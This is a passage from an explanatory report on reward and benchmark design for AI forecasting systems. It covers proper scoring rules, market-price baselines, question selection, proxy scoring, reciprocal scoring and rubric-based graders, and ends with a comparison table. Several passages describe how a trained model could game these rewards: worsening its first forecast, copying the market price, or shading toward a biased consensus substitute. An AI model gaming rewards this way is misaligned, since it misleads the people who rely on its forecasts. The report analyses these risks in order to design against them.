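The developer should store the first answer before revealing the market price and give each answer its own strictly proper score. Rewarding only the improvement would train the system to make its first forecast as bad as possible. Making two forecasts takes more compute than making one, and the system may stick to its first answer after seeing the price. Asking for the two forecasts in separate sessions avoids this anchoring, but random variation between runs makes the comparison noisier.

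Foresight Arena uses a related procedure to stop agents from copying each other. Each agent submits a coded fingerprint of its forecasts before the deadline and reveals the forecasts afterwards, so no agent can see another's forecasts in time to copy them or change its own after the deadline. Agents can still copy the market price, which remains public.

### Choosing and counting questions

The same evidence improves a forecaster's score more on some questions than on others. Finding the room booking moves the honest forecast from 30% to 40%, which improves the score by 0.01 relative to the price. If the price were 5%, the same booking would move the forecast to only 7.6%, which would improve the score by about 0.0007. Detecting that advantage at two standard errors would take about 1,700 independent questions instead of 380. Even a forecaster who knew that an event priced at 5% wouldn't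 happen would gain only 0.0025.

Afifi and colleagues therefore left out questions with prices near 0% or 100%, and chose in advance to report separately on those priced between 30% and 70%. On these 104 questions, their trained model scored 0.274 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.281, a lead of 0.007, compared with 0.002 on the full set. Both did worse than the market price, which scored 0.232, and a constant forecast of 50%, which would have scored 0.25, so the wider gap doesn't show that either model had useful insight.

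Selecting questions by their market price on the forecast date doesn't bias the test, because every forecaster could have known that price. But a test limited to uncertain questions can't measure how well a system forecasts rare events, and a system trained only on such questions may never learn when to forecast 1%.

Using many questions makes luck less likely to hide a small advantage and, at least in some contests, reduces the gain from strategic distortion. In simulations by Sempere and Lawsen, a perfect forecaster competed against 30 others on five questions about numerical quantities. Honest answers put it in the top three 13.5% of the time, and distorting two answers raised this to 17.3%. With about ten questions, distorting a single answer helped much less. But more questions don't always move the best report closer to the forecaster's true belief. In the 100-bill contest described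 earlier, the better-informed forecaster still had the best chance of beating a copier by staying close to the price.

The questions also have to be independent. ForecastBench repeats each dataset question for eight dates, and Murphy notes that the answers can be related. If the differences in score between two forecasters have a correlation of one half across those dates, the eight answers carry about as much information as 1.8 independent ones. Collecting unrelated questions takes longer, and a developer with little time may end up with only short-term questions.

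A benchmark can also publish the score of a forecaster that copies the market price. ForecastBench includes one called the Imputed Forecaster, and Dominus found that it matches the due-date market price on every resolved market question. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar reference line in its test on 126 Polymarket questions. The reference line scores 0.134, while the best AI agent scores 0.147 and GPT-5.5 scores 0.205. Lower scores are better, so none of the agents beat the market.

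Publishing this line takes little effort, but it doesn't change what a model learns in training. It can also encourage copying if a developer treats it as a pass mark on a short test. The comparison is fair only if the price is for the same questions and dates from a time when the forecasters could have seen it.

### Scoring before the outcome

All of these scores need an outcome, and some questions won't have one for years. A developer can score forecasts sooner against a substitute, such as a crowd's forecast. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) shows that if the penalty is the squared distance from the substitute, a forecaster does best by reporting the substitute's expected value. Honesty is therefore strictly best only when the substitute is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the true probability.

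If the forecast on the budget bill is scored against today's price, as in training on market prices, the best report is 30%. The best report rises to 40% if the forecast is scored against a later price that reflects the booking, and it is 35% if there is only an even chance that traders will have heard about the booking by the later date. The pull toward the consensus returns whenever the forecaster knows something that the substitute for the outcome will never reflect, as could happen under ForecastBench's original rule for open questions.

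The 2017 study used a different substitute, the average forecast pushed away from 50%. Its formula squares the odds, so an average of 70% becomes about 84%. On data from 426 members of the Good Judgment Project and 98 questions, scores based on this substitute predicted forecasters' later accuracy almost as well as scores based on real outcomes. But the adjustment suits a crowd that is too cautious and can mislead with other crowds. It would turn the bill's 30% into 16%, and the forecaster would score best by reporting 16%.

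Witkowski and colleagues acknowledge that any crowd average will be slightly biased, but think forecasters are unlikely to know the direction of the bias well enough to exploit it. That is less reassuring for AI training, because a model can learn to exploit a bias without identifying it. The study tested only how well the scores measured accuracy, not whether people reported honestly when their pay depended on the scores.

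### Predicting other forecasters

Some questions will never have an outcome, such as how many lives a policy would have saved if a government had adopted it. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing skilled forecasters into separate groups and rewarding each person for predicting the other group's median. If everyone expects the other group to research the question carefully, the best way to predict its answer may be to do the same.

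The researchers tested a version of this on ten questions that would soon have answers, on topics such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. 1,284 participants remained after exclusions. One group was told they would be scored against the outcomes, another that they would be scored against a panel of superforecasters, and a third that accuracy wouldn't affect their pay. Median standardised error, where lower is better, was −0.53 for the group scored against outcomes, −0.52 for the group scored against superforecasters, and −0.34 for the third group. The first two groups spent similar amounts of time on the task.

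The result is encouraging, but on a second measure, which used people's full range of estimates, predicting superforecasters did slightly worse than predicting outcomes. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that the experiment was closer to proxy scoring, because participants predicted a more skilled group instead of their equals. Most participants also had only public information, so the study provides little evidence about whether people would report something the superforecasters had missed.

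In theory, forecasters should ignore information that the other group probably hasn't seen. Karger and colleagues give the example of an untranslated article in an uncommon language. On the budget bill, a forecaster who expects the other group to miss the room booking should report 30%.

Their remedy is to use large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that nobody finds it is 0.5%. Sharing is essential because the score depends on the team's median. If only five people know about the booking and keep it to themselves, the median stays at 30%. Fifty copies of the same AI model would be less useful because they are likely to run similar searches and miss the same evidence.

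Shared prior beliefs give forecasters a reason to shade toward the consensus even when everyone's evidence is equally good. Karger and colleagues prove that honesty is best in a model where forecasters start with no view about which answers are likelier, so there is no consensus to shade toward. In the growth example, everyone starts from 2%, and one forecaster's signal of 4% gives an honest forecast of 3%. That forecaster expects the others' signals to average 3% and their honest forecasts to average 2.5%, so the best report for matching them is 2.5%. If the others reason the same way, the best report drops to 2.25%, and eventually to 2%. If all the forecasters care equally about the truth and about matching the others, this one settles at 2.67%.

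This method can also fail in a simpler way. If everyone expects the others to give a lazy answer, giving the same one earns the full reward. Karger and colleagues suggest recruiting people with good records and including some who are known to work hard. They also mention having judges reward good written reasoning.

Chai and colleagues automated that last idea for training. A second language model, which didn't know the outcome, graded each stage of a forecasting model's research on 15 criteria, such as whether it used reliable sources and had a sound basis for its probability. On their Polymarket questions, this training improved the Brier score from 0.162 to 0.147. The forecasting model can be rewarded before the event is decided, but nothing guarantees that the honest forecast gets the highest grade. A grader that relies on the market price might rate 30% on the budget bill as well supported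 as 40%.

A developer can check for conformity to consensus on questions that have already resolved. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) describes a similar check on human forecasters. A language model grades their written explanations against 60 patterns, and the researchers test whether the grades predict accuracy. They measure accuracy relative to the median of the previous 11 people's forecasts, so a forecaster gets no credit for repeating that median.

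### The designs compared

The table applies each design to the budget bill. The Brier and market rewards are relative to the price's score. The last three rows show the negative of the squared distance from the substitute.

| Design | Best report | Copying 30% earns | Honest 40% earns | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score minus the price's | 40% | 0 | 0.01 | Takes many questions to separate skill from luck |
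| Hanson's market rule | 40% | 0 | 0.023 nats | Repeat participants may bluff |
| Profit on one contract | Anything above 30% | 0 | 10 cents | Ignores the size of the disagreement |
| Score of the average of report and price | 50% | 0 | 0.0075 | Rewards exaggeration |
| ELF against one copier | 40% | 50% chance of winning | 50.5% chance | Winner is nearly random |
| Distance from today's price | 30% | 0 | −0.01 | Rewards copying |
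| Distance from a later price that reflects the booking | 40% | −0.01 | 0 | Fails if traders never learn of the booking |
| Distance from the median of a group unaware of the booking | 30% | 0 | −0.01 | Rewards only shared information |
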